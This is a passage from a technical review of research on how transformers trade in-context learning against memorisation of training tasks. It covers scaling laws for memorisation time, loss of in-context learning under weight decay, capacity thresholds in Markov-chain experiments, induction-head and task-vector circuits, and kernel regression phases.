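The exponent is probably not universal either. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that memorisation time grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, with exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1, in GPT-style transformers and in transformers trained to remove noise from data. Those exponents are for the time at which memorisation begins to show, so they are not directly comparable with the MLP's. If the MLP had an exponent of 1, in-context learning would still be in a race with memorisation, but the threshold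 K\* would grow only in proportion to the prompt length N, so doubling N would double K\* instead of multiplying it by 2.7.

All measurements of the scaling law come from one MLP design, with a width of 512 and one learning rate. Nguyen and Reddy say that whether capacity or speed sets the threshold depends on the architecture, and that capacity may matter in other settings. For example, a sufficiently small MLP could not memorise 10,000 items however long it trained. By their criterion, I_K(∞) would then be infinite, and ICL would eventually appear because the MLP lacked capacity.

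The assumption that memorising and ICL contribute separately has some support beyond the scaling law. Once a network has learned ICL, the theory predicts a fixed relation between its losses on the two tests. On the ICL test, where the prompt contains a copy of the query, the loss is about e^(−w). On the IWL test, where it does not, attention settles on some other item, whose label is wrong half the time, and the average loss is about w/2. At w = 5, the ICL loss is 0.007 and the IWL loss is 2.5, compared with 0.69 for guessing. As such a network improves on the ICL test, its IWL loss rises because it makes wrong predictions with more confidence. In the runs where ICL later faded, the transformers' losses closely followed the predicted relation. This is good evidence for the separation in this network, but Nguyen and Reddy note that it is unclear how well the result extends to larger models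 with many interacting parts, or to natural tasks where memorising and generalising are harder to distinguish.

Once a network has learned ICL on the labelling task, memorising the data would also do little to reduce its training loss. In linear regression, memorising would still reduce the loss, so memorisation and ICL could keep competing long after ICL has appeared.

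## How long does memorisation take as data grow, and does in-context learning survive it?

Nguyen and Reddy measured how long their MLP took to memorise, because they knew of no theory that predicts it. For a different task, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives how much data memorisation and in-context learning each need. The task is the urn problem of Wurgaft and colleagues with topics in place of urns and words in place of balls. There are K topics, V words in the vocabulary and n training documents, each with N words from a single topic.

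The two predictors also carry over. The memorising predictor infers which stored topic probably produced the words so far, and the generalising predictor uses the add-one counting rule.

### How much data each solution needs

A memoriser has to learn V − 1 probabilities for each topic, since the last one follows from the rest. Estimating p free numbers from m observations typically adds about p/(2m) to the average loss. If the learner can tell which documents share a topic, it has about nN/K words from each, so its excess loss over the memorising predictor is

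$$\frac{V-1}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{nN}=\frac{K(V-1)}{2nN}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen prove that for large n the same law holds for an ideal learner that must infer the topics itself. No learner with the same documents can do better on average, so the data needed for memorising grow in proportion to K.

The counting rule is easier to learn. Cagnetta and Christensen treat it as a table of V × V numbers that determines how much each word's count raises the score of every word. (In the correct table, each word raises only its own score.) The table has V² entries however many topics there are, and estimating them costs about V²/(2nN) in loss. Using the table pays off once this cost is smaller than G, the average improvement of the counting rule over guessing all words equally often. The two solutions therefore become available at roughly

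$$n_{\text{ICL}}=\frac{V^2}{2NG},\qquad n_{\text{mem}}=\frac{KV}{N}.$$

One of their examples has 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words. A memoriser must store about 512 × 32 = 16,384 numbers. Since 128 documents contain 16,384 words, the training data reach one word per stored number at 128 documents. G is about 0.23 here, which puts in-context learning at about 17 documents. Changing only the number of topics gives:

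| Topics (K) | Documents for in-context learning | Documents for one word per stored number |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 | 8 |
| 128 | 17 | 32 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1,024 |

With fewer than about 70 topics, the model can memorise before it can learn in context, and there is no in-context stage. With more topics, the in-context stage lengthens in proportion to K.

These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. At 128 documents, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.48. A learner that guessed all words equally often instead of knowing the topic would lose only 0.41, so the formula does not apply yet. At 1,280 documents it gives 0.05. Memorisation starts to help at around one word per stored number and takes many times more data to complete.

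This derivation assumes no limit on how much the learner can store. In-context learning comes first because a few dozen documents are enough to learn the counting rule but contain too little information about the 512 topics. Memorisation can therefore come late even in a network that has spare capacity and trains perfectly. This is closer to the kinetic explanation than to the capacity explanation, although the delay here comes from missing information rather than slow training.

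### How closely transformers follow the theory

Cagnetta and Christensen rely on experiments, not a proof, to argue that a transformer learns the counting rule as a table of V² numbers. They trained transformers with one attention layer and one MLP, without weight decay, on twelve combinations of V and K. For each dataset size, they searched for the best width, batch size, learning rate and training length, then kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training topics.

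The loss on the training topics, plotted against the number of words per stored number, followed the same curve for all twelve combinations. On large datasets, the excess loss shrank in proportion to 1/n, as the theory predicts. Documents of 128, 256 and 512 words also gave the same curve. The agreement is impressive because the theory has no constants to fit.

On new topics, the loss first fell at the predicted scale, whatever the value of K. It then rose steeply at around one word per stored number, when the networks began to memorise. This rise disappeared when the researchers instead picked the checkpoint from each run that did best on new topics. So even networks that ended up memorising a large dataset had been good at new topics earlier in training.

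Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that a classical method, which recovers the topics from how often pairs of words occur together, needs data that grow as K² rather than in proportion to K.

However, the theory counts different documents, so it gives the number of training steps only when the network sees each document once. The search also chose wider networks for larger K, so the experiments show what a network of suitable size can do. A network of fixed size could fall behind the theory as K grows.

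### Why the growth laws differ

Memorisation has grown as K^0.7, as K^0.47 and faster than K in the experiments described so far. A further law comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, who trained two-layer transformers on random labels. They measured each dataset by f, the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that it would fill. The number of passes over the data needed for 99% training accuracy was approximately

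$$12.1\,e^{11.1f}$$

for f between 0.02 and 0.51. A dataset that fills 10% of the capacity takes about 37 passes, one that fills 20% takes 111, and one that fills 40% takes about 1,030. Each pass also takes longer on a larger dataset, so going from 10% to 20% requires six times as much training in total.

| Setting | Growth with K | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (Raventós and colleagues) | K^0.47, up to 2^10 tasks | Step at which the network starts to move away from ridge regression |
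| Labelling task, MLP alone (Nguyen and Reddy) | K^0.7 | The MLP's average error, added up over training |
| Images with random labels (Attri and Guth) | K plus a constant | Total exposures before 95% training accuracy |
| Topics (Cagnetta and Christensen) | K | Documents needed to approach the memorising predictor |
| Urns (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Faster than K | Step at which memorisation takes over |
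| Random labels, fixed network (Song and Ye) | K times an exponential in K | Total exposures before 99% training accuracy |

The exponents in these laws describe different quantities. The urn law gives the time of an event that can happen far later than the event timed by the regression law, and the K^0.7 law doesn't give the time of any event. A few items that are slow to be memorised hardly change the MLP's total error, but they can determine when a network reaches 99% accuracy.

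The topic law and the urn law come from the same kind of data, but one is linear and the other is faster than linear. They are consistent because the topic law gives the least data from which a well-tuned network can memorise, while the urn law gives the time a particular network takes to do it.

The tasks also differ in what the network has to store. In the labelling task, seeing an item once reveals its label with certainty. With 128 queries per step, a network answers one query about each of 10,000 items, on average, in about 80 steps, yet runs near the threshold lasted up to 450,000 steps. Nearly all of the memorisation time in those runs must therefore be the time gradient descent takes to store labels the network has already seen. A document, by contrast, gives only a rough sample of its topic's probabilities, so a learner needs more documents however well it trains. Cagnetta and Christensen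 prefer to call their first solution "specialised" because it stores the topics and not the training documents.

Under Song and Ye's law, a network that is one-fifth full takes three times as long per example to memorise its data as one that is one-tenth full. This complicates the dispute between capacity and speed, because capacity can influence when in-context learning emerges long before the network is full. It is unclear how far this applies to the labelling task. If the 10,000 labels at the threshold fill 2% to 7% of the MLP's capacity, as estimated earlier, Song and Ye's formula implies an exponent of about 1.2 to 1.8 there, but the measured exponent was 0.7.

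An exponent below 1 could arise if networks get better at memorising with practice. Nguyen and colleagues found such an effect in transformers trained on random 100-bit sequences. After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy immediately dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen, although the old and new sequences had nothing in common. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

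If the rate of memorising grows with training time as t^b, the time needed to store K equally frequent items grows as K^(1/(1+b)). An exponent of 0.7 then requires only mild acceleration, with b about 0.43. Nguyen and colleagues estimated b between 2 and 6 for their sequences. They attribute part of the speed-up to attention heads that learn to pass on a usable summary of any sequence. An MLP trained alone has no such heads, so something else must explain why the time grows more slowly than K in the labelling task.

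Training settings also affect how long memorisation takes. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, large sets of random-pixel images no longer needed fewer exposures per image, and some of the networks never finished memorising. An exponent measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the threshold K\* in another.

### In-context learning can disappear again

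A network that has learned to solve new tasks can later lose that ability. Singh and colleagues discovered this in 2023 by extending training on the character-labelling task that Chan and colleagues had used. The earlier runs ended after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the ICL test had peaked, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million. In these longer runs, accuracy on the ICL test rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues called this loss transience.

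Networks of every depth tested lost in-context learning, and deeper ones did not lose it more slowly. The loss also occurred when word vectors from the LLaMA language models replaced the images. Making some classes moderately more common than others delayed both the peak and the decline of in-context learning, but with an extreme imbalance it never appeared.

In wider networks, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more gradually. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve, extra width consistently helped memorisation but did not consistently help in-context learning. If only the ability to memorise mattered, the wider networks should therefore have lost in-context learning sooner. They suggest that the two strategies compete for space in the vectors that the transformer passes between its layers, and that wider vectors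 leave room for both.

### How weight decay could remove it

Nguyen and Reddy propose a different cause. In their model, memorisation continues slowly after in-context learning appears, until the MLP can answer without help from attention. Weight decay then shrinks the attention weights that are no longer needed.

After in-context learning has appeared, the loss in their model is approximately

$$\mathcal L\approx c_3\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,\qquad c_3=\left\langle e^{-\phi}\right\rangle.$$

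Here w is the strength with which attention copies the label, as before, and λ is the strength of weight decay on w. φ is the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label, and the angle brackets denote an average over the training items. So c₃ is about 1 before the MLP has memorised anything and falls towards zero as it memorises. The best value of w balances the two terms:

$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\lambda}.$$

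The table shows this balance for λ = 0.001, the value Nguyen and Reddy used to produce transience in their minimal model. The last column is the probability that attention alone would give to the copied label.

| c₃ | Copying strength w | Probability of the copied label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |

In-context learning fades when c₃ has fallen to about λ. The MLP can reduce c₃ to that level, since c₃ fell below 0.00001 when Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP alone. The MLP also gives confident but arbitrary answers for new items, and once these outweigh the weakened attention signal, accuracy on the ICL test falls to chance.

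In this model, weight decay on attention also leaves some error for the MLP to learn from. As long as the network relies on attention, the remaining prediction loss at the balance point equals λw. Without this weight decay, w keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time, and the error keeps shrinking. The MLP then has less and less error to drive memorisation, so in-context learning persists.

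The transformer experiments are consistent with this account. In-context learning faded when attention had much stronger weight decay than the MLP, and it faded sooner as attention's weight decay increased. It was still present at the end of the run when that decay was very weak, and it never appeared when the decay was very strong.

Singh and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which weight decay on attention causes the loss of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues' networks lost in-context learning without any weight decay, and adding moderate decay to all the weights preserved it for as long as the networks were trained. When they applied decay to one type of layer at a time, decay on the attention layers did not prevent the loss, while decay on the MLPs or the image encoder reduced it.

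Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge this puzzle and point out that in a real transformer the output of attention may pass through the MLP, so weight decay on the MLP can slow both strategies. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contain an exact copy of the query, which attention can pick out almost perfectly, while in the character task attention generally has to match different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention never matches perfectly, which leaves a small loss that memorising can remove. If so, memorisation has an advantage in that task even without weight decay, but they did not test this. I think Nguyen and Reddy's mechanism is well supported for their own network but unproven for others.

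In the topic task, memorising the topics has a clear advantage over counting because it predicts words better. Cagnetta and Christensen's networks lost in-context learning as the training set grew, even without weight decay. They conclude that this loss is inevitable with enough data unless something restricts the network's parameters or its training. Capacity could be one such restriction, since Gibson and colleagues' transformer memorised only some of its Markov chains when there were more than about 256.

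### Where the memorised tasks are stored

If memorisation hides in-context learning without erasing it, removing the memorised information should restore some of that ability. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small transformer with three blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP. The transformer was trained on 5-dimensional linear regression, with few enough tasks that it first became good at new tasks and then memorised the training tasks.

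For each layer, Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much small changes in the weights affect the network's output. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, which can be ranked by how sensitive the output is to changes along them. A direction that helps with many examples should rank above one that serves only a few memorised examples, because its effects add up in the average over the data. They then kept the part of a layer's weights that lay along the top-ranked directions and set the rest to zero, without retraining.

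Applying this procedure to the second block's MLP made the network better at new tasks and worse at memorised ones. On new tasks, the network regained about half the performance it had lost between its earlier peak and the end of training. Applying the procedure to the same block's attention layer made the network worse at both kinds of task.

That MLP therefore stores at least some of the memorised information, in directions that have little effect on the output on average. The network must also have retained part of its method for new tasks, because deleting weights cannot train a new one. Singh and colleagues' finding that weight decay on the MLPs helps preserve in-context learning also supports this.

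But the MLPs of the first and third blocks did not show the effect, so the result does not establish a general rule that MLPs memorise and attention generalises. The experiment also does not explain the missing half of the gap. The network may have lost part of its earlier method, other layers may hold more memorised information, or the deletion may have damaged something useful. Bernstein and colleagues examined each layer separately, which ignores information spread across layers, and they warn that larger models may behave differently. In an image classifier that had memorised pictures of random noise, the same procedure separated the noise from the real images in the first layer but not in the last.

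Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly with one-layer networks that forgot the first set of random sequences after training on the second. When the researchers restored the MLP weights from before the switch but kept the final attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance again, so the MLP weights must have held information specific to those sequences. But when they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the networks failed to learn the sequences at all. How much an MLP can memorise inside a transformer therefore depends partly on what attention passes to it.

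## When does limited capacity decide the outcome?

Limited capacity could stop memorisation from replacing in-context learning. It seems to do so in the transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains, but only with thousands of tasks. With about a hundred tasks, the speed of learning decides the outcome.

Each task is a Markov chain over 10 states, defined by a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version of the task. Gibson and colleagues drew K random tables before training. Each training sequence contained up to 256 states from one of these chains, and the transformer predicted every state from the ones before it. In their main runs, K ranged from 8 to 1,024 and training lasted a million steps of 128 sequences each.

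The transformer has two layers and a width of 64. Each layer has one attention block and an MLP with a single hidden layer of 256 units.

### Four ways to predict the next state

The network can memorise the training chains or use a general method. Either way, it can rely on how often each state occurs in the sequence or on how often one state follows another.

| | From single states | From pairs of neighbouring states |
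|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state in proportion to how often it has occurred | Predict what has usually followed the current state |
| Memorising | Identify the training chain from the state frequencies, then use its stored table | Identify the training chain from the transitions, then use its stored table |

For new chains, generalising from pairs is the best strategy. Suppose the current state has occurred 20 times before, and state 7 followed it 8 times. This strategy adds one to the count for each of the 10 possible next states, so it gives state 7 a probability of (8 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 30%.

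On training chains, memorising from pairs does better than the counting rule because 256 states are too few to estimate a whole table, which has 90 free numbers, 9 in each row. By the p/(2m) estimate used for topics, the counting rule adds about 90/(2 × 256) ≈ 0.18 to the loss at the end of a full sequence, and more before that. Identifying a stored chain takes much less evidence. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains, an ideal memoriser nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states. The counting rule needs about 10,000 states to become comparable.

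Nearly all the networks begin by generalising from single states. What they learn next depends on the number of chains.

| Training chains | What the network learns next | What happens with enough training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorising, first from single states and then gradually from pairs | It goes on memorising |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Generalising from pairs, quite suddenly | Memorising takes over |
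| More than about 7,000 | Generalising from pairs, quite suddenly | It goes on generalising |

Park and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in a similar transformer. Predictions for new chains improved abruptly when the number of training chains reached about 64. With 128 chains, predictions improved after about 600 training steps and later got worse.

### The circuits for generalising and memorising

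To find out which components carry out each strategy, Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between them one at a time. They replaced what each connection transmitted with its average over many sequences, then measured how much the network's predictions changed.

The network generalises from pairs with an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers. Suppose the sequence so far is 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 4, 3. The first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each position. The second attends to positions where this record matches the current state, 3. Both such positions contain a 7, so the network gives 7 a high probability. This requires no information about the training chains.

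Memorising from pairs uses both attention layers and both MLPs:

1. The first attention layer again records the previous state at each position.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The result, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, indicates which chain produced the sequence.
4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for that chain.

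The first MLP is necessary because attention alone would lose the order of the states. For example, the sequences ABABAB and AAABBB contain A and B equally often. If the vector for a pair were just the sum of one vector for each state, the average of these vectors would depend almost entirely on how often A and B occur, so it would barely distinguish the two sequences. The MLP can give the pair AB its own vector, so the average reflects how often B follows A.

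Gibson and colleagues tested this account by replacing one sequence's task vector with another's. The network then made predictions using the other sequence's chain but the original sequence's current state. The second MLP evidently relies on the task vector to identify the chain.

The researchers traced the memorising circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. Networks trained on 64 or 128 chains did much worse when they removed all connections outside this circuit, although swapping task vectors still had the expected effect. The circuit therefore only partly describes how networks memorise larger numbers of chains, which are the cases that matter for the limit near 7,000.

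### Why speed sets the lower threshold

Gibson and colleagues searched for the smallest K at which an induction head formed within 10,000 training steps, and found this lower threshold to be about 94 chains.

A rough calculation suggests that the network has plenty of capacity at this point. It has about 91,000 parameters, and each chain requires 90 numbers.

| Chains | Numbers to store | Parameters per number |
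|---|---|---|
| 94 | 8,460 | 11 |
| 256 | 23,040 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1 |
| 7,000 | 630,000 | 0.15 |

Language models trained on biographies can store 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the network would have about 22 bits for each number at 94 chains. At 7,000 chains, it would have only 0.3 bits for each, so a stored table would hold very little information about any one number. The true capacity may be lower, and the network also needs parameters to identify the chain. Even so, it has far more room for each number at the 94-chain threshold than at the 7,000-chain one.

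To explain the lower threshold, Gibson and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Training increases the weight ϑ when circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The weight also affects how fast each circuit learns. At ϑ = 0.9, the gradient for circuit a is multiplied by 0.9 and the gradient for circuit b by 0.1. If ϑ adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which one the network develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. This equation illustrates a race between the circuits, but Gibson and colleagues did not derive it from the full transformer.

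Adding chains slows memorising but hardly affects how long the induction head takes to form. The head starts to form from weak regularities that random chains share. For instance, a random 10-state chain returns to the same state after two steps with an average probability of 10.8%, rather than 10%. Training therefore slightly favours attention to the previous state in the first layer, however many chains there are.

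Slowing the generalising circuit roughly doubled this threshold without changing the network's capacity, which is still the best evidence for the race. Gibson and colleagues multiplied the gradients for attention to the previous state by 0.1 and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. The intervention is well targeted because the memorising strategy that competes at this threshold uses single-state frequencies and does not need the previous state. In a check with plain gradient descent, the change delayed generalising in networks trained on many chains but did not affect memorising in networks trained on few.

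The threshold only doubled, although the learning rate fell tenfold. It should have risen tenfold if memorising time were proportional to K and the whole generalising circuit had learned ten times more slowly. But the intervention slowed only one part of that circuit, so the circuit as a whole probably slowed by less than tenfold. The experiment supports a race between memorising and generalising, but it isn't enough to determine exactly how memorising time depends on K.

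Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence raised the threshold about tenfold, but this experiment has a second weakness. Each chain gets its own vector of 64 trainable numbers, so at 940 chains the network has about 60,000 extra parameters, two thirds as many as it started with. The capacity explanation would therefore also predict a higher threshold. The experiment agrees with the kinetic explanation but, unlike the slowing experiment, does little to rule out the capacity explanation.

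Memorising from single states becomes slower to learn as the number of chains, K, grows. It also becomes less accurate, because more chains have similar state frequencies. In sequences of 256 states, its loss eventually exceeds that of generalising from pairs. However, slowing the generalising circuit also moved the threshold, without changing how well either strategy could ultimately predict.

The evidence here is weaker in one respect than in the labelling task, where Nguyen and Reddy could predict how the threshold depends on prompt length. Gibson and colleagues have a theory of how long an induction head takes to form in sequences of different lengths. It works for simplified transformers trained with plain gradient descent but fails for transformers with the position encoding used in their main experiments, so it cannot be used for a comparable test.

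### The limit near 7,000 chains

Between the two thresholds, the network first generalises and later memorises. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the sudden start of generalising until the training loss fell below that of the counting rule. A network can only reach such a low loss if it has stored something about its training chains. This takeover time followed

$$\Delta\tau_K\propto(K_2^*-K)^{-\gamma},$$

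where the exponent γ is about 2 and the limit K₂\* is about 7,000 chains. As K approaches the limit, the takeover time grows without bound.

For K = 1,000, the distance to the limit is 6,000 chains, and for K = 6,000 it is 1,000. The second distance is one sixth of the first, so the takeover takes 6² = 36 times as long. The table compares this law with one that has no limit, where the takeover time grows as K².

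| Chains (K) | Takeover time with a limit of 7,000 | Takeover time growing as K² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 25 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 36 |
| 6,900 | 3,600 | 48 |
| 12,000 | Never | 144 |

The two laws agree at 6,000 chains but have very different shapes. Runs just below a limit would give the clearest evidence for it, but they also take the longest. No finite run above 7,000 chains can confirm that memorising never takes over. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss was still falling slowly, and that such a network might eventually memorise.

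They therefore made a second estimate, based on how many chains a network had memorised. They counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on sequences from that chain was at least 0.001 lower than the counting rule's. Networks trained on unlimited chains had nothing to memorise, but their loss on a given chain still typically differed from the counting rule's by about 0.001, so smaller differences could be chance.

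With more than about 256 chains, the fraction of chains that a network had memorised rose during training and then levelled off below 1. The estimated final fraction fell as the number of chains increased, and a straight line through these estimates reached zero at about 5,000 chains.

Gibson and colleagues consider this estimate consistent with the one of 7,000. The two are similar in size, but at 6,000 chains one implies that memorising takes over very late and the other that the network never memorises any chain. Both are extrapolations, so the limit is better thought of as several thousand chains than as exactly 7,000.

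The straight line is also not what we would expect if the network simply filled up. If it had room for 1,000 chains, it could memorise half of 2,000 and a tenth of 10,000, so the fraction would keep shrinking but never reach zero. If the fraction does reach zero, the network must store fewer chains when it is trained on more. This could happen because it spreads its capacity over all the chains until none of its stored tables is accurate enough to be useful, or because it can no longer tell the chains apart. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

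In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, a takeover can also take extremely long because memorising has almost no advantage left. This is unlikely to explain the limit here, because an ideal memoriser should still have a clear advantage at 7,000 chains. Identifying the right chain among 7,000 takes less than 6 bits more than identifying it among 128. For random chains of this kind, each observed transition provides on average about 1.3 bits of evidence against a wrong chain, so a few more transitions should usually be enough. If memorising no longer has an advantage at 7,000 chains, the cause is probably the network and not the data.

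Over a narrow range of K, however, the faster-than-linear growth in their formula could be hard to tell from the start of a divergence. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to show a capacity limit, and the falling fraction of memorised chains is important additional evidence.

With a limit of this kind, longer training would extend memorisation less and less. If the exponent is 2, quadrupling the time since generalising began halves the remaining distance to the limit. For example, if memorising has taken over in networks with up to 1,000 chains by some time, it will have taken over in those with up to 4,000 after four times as long, and up to 5,500 after sixteen times as long.

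This may help explain why quadrupling the training of Raventós and colleagues' small regression network did not visibly move its threshold. If the threshold was already more than a third of the way to a capacity limit, the law would predict that it less than doubled, and their experiment could have missed an increase that small. However, nobody has shown that regression networks follow this law. The study's largest network also seemed to have far more capacity than it needed, so it would require a different explanation.

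### Where the bottleneck lies

Gibson and colleagues suspected that the limit came from the memorising circuit, and built a reduced model of it to find out which part was responsible. The model has no trainable attention layers. The first MLP receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, and the model averages its outputs to obtain the task vector φ. The second MLP then predicts the next state from φ and the current state x:

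$$\varphi_n=\big\langle \mathrm{MLP}_1(x_{i+1},x_i)\big\rangle_{i<n},\qquad z_n=\mathrm{MLP}_2(x_n,\varphi_n)$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the sequence so far, and z contains the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

This model cannot form an induction head. Its capacity threshold is the number of chains at which its training loss no longer falls below the counting rule's. The researchers measured this threshold for MLPs of different depths and task vectors of different sizes, with up to 400,000 training steps per run.

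Giving the first MLP a second hidden layer made almost no difference. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the second MLP reduced the threshold about tenfold, from somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to roughly 100. Turning pairs of states into useful vectors seems to be much easier than storing the tables and retrieving the right one.

The threshold also depended on the size of the task vector. Below 100 dimensions, it grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the growth became steeper above about 60. One reason to expect rapid growth is that the number of distinguishable vectors increases exponentially with their dimension. If each component could take only two distinguishable values, for example, every extra component would double the number of possible vectors. But a larger task vector is not enough by itself, because the second MLP must still store a table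 for each chain.

A task vector with about 100 dimensions can hold the frequencies of all 10 × 10 possible transitions in the sequence. The second MLP can then calculate next-state probabilities from these frequencies without having stored any chain. With enough training chains, the reduced model matched the counting rule on new chains too. The same circuit can therefore memorise or generalise, depending on how much information the task vector can carry. In the main transformer, the vectors have only 64 dimensions and must also carry the current state.

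These results make the second MLP the most likely bottleneck, but one reason for caution is that the reduced model behaves differently from the full transformer. The full transformer's second MLP has one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the reduced model has a threshold of only about 100 chains, far below 7,000, and it reaches the thousands only with an extra hidden layer. The full transformer may do better because it has other useful connections, or because it can add stored information to its induction head's predictions instead of relying on the memorising circuit alone. In either case, the reduced model is stronger evidence about which components matter than about why the number is 7,000.

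The other reason is that depth may affect learning speed as well as capacity. A run of 400,000 steps shows what a network can learn in that time, which may be less than it could represent. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger transformers need fewer presentations of a random sequence to memorise it, so a smaller MLP might fail partly because it learns more slowly. Song and Ye showed that memorising also slows as a network fills up, so the effects of speed and capacity may be hard to separate even in principle. Gibson and colleagues say only that the upper threshold is "likely" due to limited expressivity, meaning the range of functions the network can represent.

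### Acquiring in-context learning and keeping it

Gibson and colleagues argue that the two thresholds reconcile the kinetic and capacity explanations. In their transformer, learning speed determines whether the network acquires in-context learning, and capacity probably determines whether the network keeps it.

Capacity does not seem to cause in-context learning to appear, even above 7,000 chains. The induction head's formation time does not depend on K, so it should form after about the same number of steps with 200 chains as with 10,000. The two networks differ only later, when the one trained on 200 chains begins to memorise. An experiment that stops soon after in-context learning appears would therefore find the lower threshold but miss the upper one.

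In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a capacity-constrained network eventually learns in context. With the Markov chains, insufficient capacity also prevents memorisation from later replacing in-context learning.

A similar distinction may apply to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds in dataset size. At one, generalising and memorising take equally long, and this threshold hardly depended on the number of parameters in the networks tested. The other is set by the architecture, and above it even very long training should not produce memorisation.

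The distinction can be tested in the Markov chain transformer by reducing the capacity of the second MLP, which should lower the upper threshold. If that threshold fell below 1,000 chains, a network trained on 1,000 would keep its ability to handle new chains instead of eventually losing it. The lower threshold should move only to the extent that the smaller MLP changes how quickly the network learns to memorise or generalise.

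## Does the answer depend on separate memorising and in-context circuits?

Nguyen and Reddy's theory assumes that one part of the network memorises while another learns in context, and that their contributions add up. Gibson and colleagues found partly distinct circuits for the two in a trained transformer. But models without this division also learn in context, and their behaviour also changes as the number of training tasks grows. In those models, it is less clear which learning processes could be racing each other.

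### Kernel regression

Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression on the linear regression task. This method predicts with a weighted sum of fixed functions of the whole prompt, and training adjusts only the weights. It behaves like an extremely wide neural network whose first layer never changes, so no circuit can form during training. It also has no storage limit to prevent memorising, and with unlimited training sequences it matches the memorising predictor exactly.

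On the way there, it goes through three phases as the number of training sequences grows:

1. It predicts from the average of the training tasks, whatever examples the prompt contains.
2. It uses the examples to estimate the task and comes close to ridge regression, even on new tasks.
3. Its estimates move towards the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rises again.

The phases occur in order of the polynomial degree each requires. The fixed functions act like polynomials in the numbers that make up the prompt, and kernel regression learns low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones. The first phase needs only degree one. The second needs degree three, because it multiplies each example's output by its input and by the new input. The third needs degree five and above.

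At the end of the second phase, the method's average estimate of a task w is roughly

$$\hat w\approx\bar w+\frac{N}{N+d+1}\,(w-\bar w),$$

where w̄ is the average training task, N the number of examples in the prompt and d the dimension. With 7 examples in 5 dimensions, the estimate covers 54% of the distance from the average task to the right one. With 96 examples in 3 dimensions, it covers 96%.

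The earlier example with stored slopes −1 and +1 supports the claim that ridge regression is approximately the low-degree part of the memorising predictor. After a single example with input 1 and output y, the memorising estimate of the slope is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that quickly flattens near −1 and +1. A learner that can so far fit only a straight line would do best with 0.8y, the line with the lowest average error on the two training tasks. Ridge regression gives the same estimate, y/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8y.

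The two agree because the best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. The slopes −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the standard normal distribution that ridge regression assumes. Only the curvature pulls the estimate towards a stored slope, and a learner acquires it only if it goes on to fit functions more complicated than a straight line.

Approximately the same thing happens in more dimensions, where the mean and covariance of the training tasks largely determine the low-degree terms. Skewness (asymmetry) enters at degree five, and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) enters in full at degree seven. A finite set of random tasks has some skewness and excess kurtosis by chance, but a normal distribution has neither, so ridge regression lacks the terms that depend on them.

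This would answer Wurgaft and colleagues' question of why a network that falls short of memorising ends up near ridge regression rather than another solution. It also reproduces part of the race. Kernel regression needs about N²d²/2 training sequences to reach the second phase, regardless of K, and the time Gibson and colleagues' induction head takes to form is similarly independent of K.

The experiments support the theory, with some limits. Exact kernel regression becomes computationally impractical long before the third phase, so Turnbull and Simon also used gradient descent to train networks with a fixed random first layer. With 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, the error on new tasks fell below the memorising predictor's somewhere between 100,000 and a million training sequences, then rose again after about 10 million. Most of these experiments used functions chosen to suit the task, leaving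 out polynomials that the solution does not need. They expect more ordinary kernels to behave the same way, given enough data.

### The same number of tasks with different statistics

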